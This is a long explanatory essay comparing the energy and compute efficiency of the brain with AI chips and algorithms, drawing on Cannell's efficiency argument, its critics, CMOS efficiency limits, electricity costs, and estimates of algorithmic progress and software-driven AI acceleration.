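Chips now manage about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so the limit is 3 million times higher, or about 6.5 orders of magnitude. Davidson and colleagues describe this as the limit for non-reversible computing, but 10 erasures per FLOP is probably too few for that. A standard 8-bit multiplier has 64 AND gates plus adders, and each gate can lose up to about one bit. A multiplier that lost only 10 bits would have to be mostly reversible inside.

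### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain on LessWrong, argued in 2022 that the brain is close to the limits of practical computers. He meant computers that erase bits as they work, as brains and all commercial chips do.

Cannell first raised the minimum energy per bit, because at Landauer's limit thermal noise would flip a bit about half the time. He put the energy of a reliable bit at about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules), roughly 50 times the limit.

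He then applied this to wires, picturing a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assuming that a bit uses its full energy again at every tile it crosses. That is roughly 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre. Low voltages with error correction might reduce it to 10 femtojoules. Real chip wires use 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and Cannell took the match as support for his model.

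He estimated that the brain's fibres have a total length of 10¹⁸ nanometres, or a million kilometres, and carry about 10 bits a second:

**10¹⁸ nanometres × 10 bits a second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt**

Cannell calculated that an analog synaptic operation with 8-bit precision needs about 100,000 charged particles and 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, synapses add 0.1 to 1 watt, bringing the minimum for the whole brain to 1 to 2 watts. He put the brain's actual power at 10 watts, so he concluded that it was within about a factor of ten of the limit.

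The synapse figure depends heavily on precision, because each extra bit requires four times as many particles. At the 4.7 bits that Olin-Ammentorp cites, synapses would need about a hundredth of the energy, and the wires would account for almost all of the minimum energy. Cannell's case therefore depends mainly on his wire model.

He also thought that GPUs were within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limits. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023) summarizes his position that computers are approaching the same frontier as the brain and that chip shrinkage is nearing its end.

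Cannell used this to argue for a slower takeoff, meaning a slower rise of AI from human ability to far beyond it. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. By that estimate, chips could still improve by about that much after AI matched the brain, but if Cannell is right, matching the brain would use up most of the room for improvement.

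Even if the brain's advantage lies in hardware, AI need not stay expensive. Cannell thought that people still lacked knowledge of the brain's algorithm. He estimated that someone with that knowledge could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month for about $1 million, and that those GPUs could then run about 1,000 copies, each using 1 kilowatt or less.

### What the critics showed

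All three winners of Gietelink Oldenziel's contest were critics of Cannell. One of them, DaemonicSigil, argued in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that Cannell had mistaken engineering difficulties for laws of physics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine could in principle recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. An 8-bit multiplication also doesn't have to be analog. DaemonicSigil put the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one at 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog version needs about 6,000. Moving information has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any energy.

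Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which lose all of this energy, and agreed that he should always say so. Specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed support parts of both positions. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that statistical physicists mostly ignore reversible computing because they consider it a non-starter.

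The wire model fared worse. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained why real wires use about as much energy as the model predicts. Charging a wire to send a bit takes energy equal to the wire's capacitance times the square of the voltage. A millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads, and Byrnes assumes 0.5 volts, which gives 50 femtojoules. About half of all bits are the same as the one before and need no charging, so the average is 25 femtojoules per bit. This calculation gives a result within the measured range without using the model's tiles.

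Chips use 0.5 volts because transistors need about that much to switch reliably. A signal on a wire would still stand out from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so today's wires use roughly 500,000 times more energy than necessary. Closing that gap would require tiny voltage converters at each transistor or a new kind of switch that works at millivolts. Byrnes thinks several such designs are sound in principle but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

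Another commenter tested the model against a real cable, calculating that 100 metres of coaxial cable carrying 160 billion bits a second would lose 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the lowest figure from Cannell's model. A coaxial cable is far too thick for a chip, so the example rules out the model as a universal law but doesn't show that chip wires could do as well. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel, who calls himself a layman, says he was very sympathetic to Cannell's view at first but now thinks the tile model is probably invalid.

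### How much room ordinary chips have

Cannell's estimate for GPUs holds up better than his wire model. The third winner, Ege Erdil, helped to write the most careful estimate of how far conventional chips can go. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, divide the energy of a 4-bit operation into two parts, switching transistors and charging wires:

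**energy per FLOP = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per unit of length × voltage²**

They assumed that the best possible chip would switch 30 to 3,000 transistors per operation, at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. The midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation for switching, and their ranges for the wires add about the same amount. They drew many random combinations from all the ranges and got an average ceiling of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule.

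Nvidia's H100 does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. This assumption puts the H100 about 207 times below the ceiling, with a range of about 40 to 1,000 times at one standard deviation in either direction. Davidson and colleagues' figure of about 200 times within the current paradigm comes from this estimate.

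The estimate covers only digital, irreversible chips that keep memory separate from arithmetic, so it leaves out any further gains from designs such as NorthPole. It also counts only short wires like those inside the arithmetic units, so a language model that spends most of its energy fetching weights would gain less than estimated.

At the ceiling, an 8-bit operation would take about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, almost the same as Cannell's estimate of 10⁻¹⁵ for an analog synapse. The brain uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per synaptic event. If one event is worth one operation, a chip at the ceiling would be roughly 20 to 200 times as efficient as the brain, so chips could keep improving after matching it.

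Reaching the ceiling would take a long time. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), a 200-fold gain would take about 16 years and a gain of 6.5 orders of magnitude would take more than 40.

### Does electricity matter to the price?

Several people who responded to Cannell doubted that energy efficiency matters much for AI. They asked why anyone would care if an AI that could do a skilled person's job used 10,000 times as much energy as a brain.

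Electricity is a small part of what an AI chip costs to own. Ho and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for an H100 in August 2023. Running it at its full 700 watts for five years, at the 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that American industry paid that year, costs about $3,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs account for about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. Including each H100's share of the rest raises its power to 1.75 kilowatts and its five-year electricity bill to about $7,700. That is about a quarter of the chip's price, and the comparison leaves out the price of the other equipment.

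The table extends the calculation to AI workers that use different amounts of power. The last column shows how many could run at once on 30 gigawatts, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI data centre capacity at the end of 2025.

| Power per AI worker | Compared with a 20-watt brain | Electricity per hour | Workers on 30 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 watts | 1 times | 0.2 cents | 1.5 billion |
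| 1.75 kilowatts (one H100 and its share of the data centre) | 88 times | 18 cents | 17 million |
| 20 kilowatts | 1,000 times | $2 | 1.5 million |
| 200 kilowatts | 10,000 times | $20 | 150,000 |

An AI that used 10,000 times as much power as a brain would need $20 of electricity an hour, less than most professionals in rich countries cost their employers. At 88 times the brain's power, the electricity would cost about 18 cents an hour. The premise that energy determines what AI costs is therefore weak for well-paid work. It is stronger for low-paid work and for tasks that take the AI much longer than a person.

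It could also become stronger over time. Ho and colleagues point out that if chips get cheaper but their efficiency stops improving, the price of computing can't fall below the cost of the electricity it uses. The arithmetic for training GPT-6 is projected to take 10¹⁶ joules, or 2.8 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $280 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Chips 200 times as efficient would cut that to $1.4 million.

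### The limit on total power

Electricity can be cheap for each AI worker and still be scarce overall. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, and its power stations generate about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Giving every worker an AI assistant that ran all day on one H100 would take about 6,100 gigawatts, including the rest of the data centre. If the whole system were 200 times as efficient, it would take 31 gigawatts, about the capacity of AI data centres at the end of 2025. Chip efficiency therefore matters much more for how many AI workers can run than for what each one costs.

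Companies can also build more power stations. Davidson and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow about 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could then increase the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these increases come to five orders of magnitude, far more than the two orders they expect from ordinary chips, though building that much would take a long time.

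The minimum power an AI needs might also affect who can build one. A commenter on the contest results argued that if superhuman AI needed at least 10 kilowatts, governments would have some hope of controlling who made it. Another replied that one rack in a data centre uses about 10 kilowatts. The first agreed that this minimum would not stop companies, but thought it would stop most individuals.

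### Chips in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have kept buying more computing power without waiting for more efficient chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If efficiency still improves by 40% a year, the power those chips draw must be growing about 1.8-fold a year. Arguing against an overnight takeoff in 2023, Cannell objected that chipmakers could not quickly increase their output even tenfold. At 2.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes two and a half years, which is fast for an industry but far slower than overnight.

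This growth is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI must wait for better chips, but it makes the limit on total power more pressing. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. AMD says that power and cooling are becoming limiting factors, according to DataCenterNews, although it has an interest in saying so because it promotes its chips as efficient. Epoch AI researchers argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think.

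Recent chips have improved faster at moving data than at arithmetic. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The first measure includes memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, the rate at which they can read and write data, has grown 4.1-fold a year. Much of the brain's advantage seems to come from keeping memory close to computation, and chipmakers are reducing the memory bottleneck in silicon, which counts against the idea that the advantage depends on living cells.

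The evidence is weakest for the premise that software cannot make up the difference. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, which imply that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every six to eight months, while chips take about two years to double their efficiency. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) reports that a year of software optimisation reduced the energy that the same models used on the same hardware.

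## If the advantage lies in algorithms: what it means for software

Better algorithms save energy on any chip, including the millions that companies already own. The brain is the main reason to expect large savings. By the simplest estimate, it computes about as fast as one H100, yet it can become expert in almost any field within 30 years. Training a leading AI model takes hundreds of times more computation than those 30 years of brain activity, so a much better learning algorithm seems to exist. It is less certain that researchers can find it or that it would run well on existing chips, but if both are true, AI could improve greatly without new hardware.

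### The gap between training and a lifetime of learning

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates how much AI software could improve once AI does all the work of AI research. It starts with the same 10²⁴ FLOP for a human lifetime of learning that Davidson and colleagues used.

They imagine an AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest company could manage by the end of the decade, and that the finished system does as much useful research per FLOP as an expert's brain. A company with 10²¹ FLOP a second could then run the equivalent of a million brains, close to the 900,000 it would need to replace 1,000 researchers this way.

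If the brain and the machine are equally efficient at tasks they have already learned, the whole difference lies in training. The machine needs 10,000 times as much computation to learn, or 4 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden widen this to between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude because the totals for both brain and machine are uncertain.

Real training runs have been smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100 hours to train, which comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the chips ran at a little over half of their peak speed. That is 500 times the compute of a lifetime of learning, or 2.7 orders of magnitude more.

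Companies seldom publish how much computation they used to train their leading models, so figures for 2026 have to be extrapolated. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites 4.5-fold annual growth in the computation used for frontier training runs and offers a guess that future growth will be slower, perhaps 3.5-fold. Starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, these rates give 2 to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by October 2026, about 3.5 orders of magnitude more than a human brain performs in a lifetime. On the same trend, training runs would not reach the 10²⁹ FLOP that Davidson and colleagues projected for GPT-6 until 2029. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so its training probably took far less than 10²⁹ FLOP.

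The true gap could be larger or smaller. If Grok 4 falls short of a human researcher, matching one at the same efficiency would take more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if each synaptic event is equivalent to 100 FLOPs, a lifetime of brain activity comes to 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4's training used only five times as much.

### Room beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden list seven ways in which a learner could outperform a person, and they guess how large a gain each would give.

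| Improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Much more data for each connection | 10 to 100,000 times |
| All learning time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better basic learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
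| Copies that share information directly instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

The 3 in the second row comes from study time, since a person studies for at most 8 hours a day and a machine can study for 24. For human variation, Davidson and Houlden roughly equate doubling the brain's lifetime computation with 30 IQ points, so 100 points would correspond to about ten times the computation. The brain's physical constraints include slow signals, local learning rules, and an inability to use one set of weights in several places, which transformers can do. For the basic algorithm, Davidson and Houlden point out that evolution searches blindly and that the genome limits how long the brain's instructions can be.

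Multiplying the low ends gives a factor of about 7,000, and multiplying the high ends gives about 90 trillion, or 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden cut the top to 10 orders of magnitude because 14 seemed extremely high and some rows probably count the same gain twice. For example, the first three rows all make up for a shortage of useful experience, and a learner with unlimited data would gain less from a better timetable than one with little data. The cut is a judgement, since nobody has measured how the rows overlap.

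Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and the brain gives a total of 6 to 16. Six months earlier, Davidson and colleagues had put the total at 9 to 17. The midpoint fell from 13 to 11, a hundredfold drop. One order of the drop comes from assuming a smaller training run, and the other from assuming less room for improvement beyond the brain.

The orders of magnitude beyond the brain are a poor guide to how much energy AI could save. Davidson and Houlden mean that the same computation could produce a more capable AI, not that much less computation could produce an equally capable one. Cutting 10²⁴ FLOP by ten orders of magnitude would leave 10¹⁴ FLOP, which the brain performs in a tenth of a second, and no learner could master a profession in that time. Davidson and Houlden also cite Epoch AI's finding that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 100-fold in three years, but they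 found no example of a much bigger gain over any period.

### Is the brain undertrained?

The largest entry in the table comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a fixed amount of training computation between a bigger model and more text. Its rule is roughly 20 tokens per weight. Davidson and Houlden treat the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as weights and assume it receives one piece of data a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ pieces. Under Chinchilla's rule, a model with that many weights would train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, two million times as many. The AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a model with the recommended balance could match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

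Taken literally, that result is implausible. At 6 FLOPs per weight per token, 4.5 orders below a lifetime of learning means

**6 × weights × (20 × weights) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP**

which gives about 500 million weights and 10 billion tokens. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights and 8 billion tokens of training text, and it couldn't do a person's job. Chinchilla's curves therefore can't describe the brain as they stand. A second of experience may hold much more than a token does, or the brain may learn more from each token. Davidson and Houlden allow for this, saying that the brain's best balance could be completely different, and their range for this row starts at only 10.

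Chinchilla's rule also minimises computation, which isn't what an animal needs. A short-lived animal with little data does better with a brain larger than the rule recommends, because extra connections help it learn more from each experience. The brain can therefore be undertrained by Chinchilla's standard and still suit its circumstances well.

Steven Byrnes thinks there is some truth in the argument but doubts that it explains much. He thinks the brain stores far less than its synapse count suggests, that the argument fits poorly with the way people's skills level off, and that the cortex's algorithm is too unlike a transformer for the same curves to apply.

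### Byrnes's gaming computer

Byrnes thinks existing hardware is more than enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that, about three years after researchers learn how to build AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, one gaming computer with an Nvidia RTX 4090 could run it at human speed.

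Byrnes estimates the brain's arithmetic by counting one FLOP for each synaptic event, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. He expects a further saving of perhaps 100-fold because running an algorithm takes much less work than simulating the machine that runs it, though he doesn't try to justify that figure in detail. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console with a 3-megahertz processor. A programmer who tried to imitate it perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, while less exact imitations had run well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes therefore treats 10¹⁴ FLOP a second as a very conservative upper bound, which is slightly above the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 graphics card can do.

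He argues that an adult brain holds only about 10 gigabytes of learned information. About a tenth of the cortex seems to store the kind of general knowledge that a language model has, and he thinks that knowledge would compress to 10¹⁰ bits. At that density, the whole cortex would hold 10¹¹ bits, or 0.001 bits per synapse. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of it about 100 times a second.

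In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books. The card's 24 gigabytes of memory couldn't hold that much, and the card could read it only 10 times a second. Byrnes still did not change his odds.

Byrnes also expects training to take little computation. Raising a newborn to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For language models, he cites an estimate that this ratio is several hundred million. Twenty years at 10¹⁴ FLOP a second comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, which a thousand RTX 4090s could do in about nine days if they could divide the work perfectly. At 450 watts each, they would use 95 megawatt-hours, which is about 1/3,000 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 but still 27 times what a brain uses in 20 years. If he is right, a change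 of algorithm on existing chips would close most of the energy gap in learning.

Critics reply that even a simple algorithm can take years to find and refine. The core of a language model can be explained briefly, but getting from the first transformers to today's models took years. Early versions of a brain-like algorithm would probably be much less efficient than the brain, so they would reach human skill on a large cluster long before they did on one card. Companies could also combine a half-finished version with language models, which would spread the gains over several years.

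Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the history of language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to only about a tenfold gain, not counting the transformer. If researchers quickly got close to the best version of that approach, they might do the same with a brain-like one, which would also be quicker to test because it would need so little computation. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence, and says that other cases, such as image classifiers, might support the opposite conclusion.

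He thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss a principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of computation and will make up for it with scale. Language models arguably do this already.

### Will it run on existing chips?

An RTX 4090 reaches 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP a second only on dense, regular arithmetic. If each synaptic event needed its own 4.7-bit weight from memory, then at 10¹⁴ events a second the card would have to read about 60,000 gigabytes a second, about 60 times what it can. Byrnes avoids this problem only by assuming that the synapses hold very little distinct information, an assumption he has already had to loosen.

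Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that evolution developed the brain's hardware and algorithm together, and software researchers working with fixed chips can't do the same. But chips might not need everything the brain needs. Byrnes thinks the whole cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, is a workaround for slow nerve signals, so an algorithm for silicon could leave it out.

Other parts may run as inefficiently on chips as the simulated cortex did. A program designed for chips should do much better than a simulation, but nobody knows how much better. Even a modest mismatch would reduce the energy savings. If an algorithm needed 500 times fewer operations but its irregular memory use kept GPUs at a tenth of their normal efficiency, it would cut energy use only 50-fold.

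### Finding algorithms takes computing power

The search for better algorithms may also need hardware. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold saving in computation that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the refinements Gundlach's team tested, such as new ways of encoding word order, saved less than twofold each.

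Their extrapolation to the training runs of 2023 accounts for a 3,360-fold saving over the LSTM. The transformer supplies a factor of 352 and Chinchilla's rule another 3.7, together 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Both save more as training runs grow. Chinchilla's rule replaced an earlier one whose error mattered little until runs became very large, and Byrnes notes that exposing it took many expensive training runs.

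Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and Houlden's estimate, calculates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that efficiency rose about 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew. If training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only about 155-fold, doubling every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer.

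This could mean that software progress would slow sharply if computing power stopped growing, or that the past is a poor guide because each new scale of hardware may reveal algorithms that nobody could have noticed before. Forethought considers both readings plausible. Later studies add to the uncertainty, and estimates of the saving from mixture of experts differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a constant twofold saving, but Forethought cites estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold, both growing with scale.

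DeepSeek was short of chips, and its final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a limited version of the H100 that Nvidia made for sale in China. Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s. But according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, DeepSeek's most important innovations work best at large scale.

Davidson and Houlden build the same concern into their forecast, which holds computing power fixed. The key number is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They start with 1.4, which was measured for image classifiers, and raise it to 4 to include better capabilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lower it to 1.2, partly because researchers would have no larger hardware to experiment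 with.

In their model, this number falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. It starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, so progress would accelerate only until then. Across the whole range of their assumptions, they give about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of recent AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten, though they put little faith in the specific numbers.

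A shortage of computing power is less of an obstacle to developing a brain-like algorithm than these results suggest. By definition, such an algorithm would reach human skill with about 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 used enough computation for 500 attempts at that scale.

### How fast software improves

Estimates of software progress differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a fall in the training computation needed for the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halves about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. They caution, as quoted by MIT CSAIL, that their method misses progress in tasks such as coding and mathematics, for which companies give models further training.

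The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how much less computation later models needed to match earlier ones, including training after the main run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose makers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of computation to compensate for inefficient algorithms. Later models could therefore easily beat them, and without those two the commenter expected a figure close to earlier estimates.

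Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that this includes some double counting. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of capacity, drop to 40% when it buys more, and return to 60% after months of programming. The programmers have made training 1.5 times more efficient, but anyone who also counts all the new chips has counted that gain twice.

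The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each rate to save a factor of 500, the gap between Grok 4's training and a lifetime of learning.

| Estimate | What it covers | Saving per year | Years to save 500-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning algorithm since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3 times | 24 |
| Forethought | Text prediction with 10¹⁸ FLOP, 2017 to 2025 | 1.9 times | 10 |
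| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 6 |
| Amodei | Training at AI companies, including better use of chips | 4 times | 4.5 |
| MIRI | Matching earlier leading models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.5 to 2.2 |

Any of these rates could slow before AI learns as efficiently as a brain. The lower rates are more relevant to the argument about the brain because they exclude the benefits of larger training runs.

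A small model called nanochat shows how many things software progress can include. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving breaks down as

**6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithm) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600**

If these guesses are right, better data contributed more to the savings than the learning algorithm did. GPT-2 learned from web pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational text. A brain-like learning algorithm would be a much larger change than any of the changes that produced these savings.

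### Progress without the brain's efficiency

AI has kept improving without learning as efficiently as a brain. Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent progress came from using more computation, and models now match people at some kinds of skilled work after training runs that use hundreds or thousands of times as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime. AI can therefore become capable without the brain's algorithm. This progress shows that companies have found it easier to buy computation than to find a replacement for that algorithm, but not that the algorithm is out of reach.

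In 2023 Byrnes was confident that building an AI as capable as von Neumann would take important new ideas. He was less sure that weaker tests of general ability would require them, and thought a much larger language model might pass those tests. Later models have reduced the number of skills that could need new ideas, but some still might.

Software savings haven't reduced AI's total energy use either, because companies have used them to build larger and more capable models. If they had a brain-like algorithm, they would probably use it to train a model far more capable than a person with their existing computing power, the use Davidson and Houlden have in mind.

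The source of the savings also matters for efforts to limit AI by limiting computing power. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research into algorithms, because the computation needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. If most of that fall depends on ever larger training runs, the cap would work better than its designers expect. But 10²⁴ FLOP is also Davidson and Houlden's figure for a human lifetime of learning, so an algorithm as efficient as the brain's could train an expert within the cap. Byrnes's version would need about a sixteenth of that computation.
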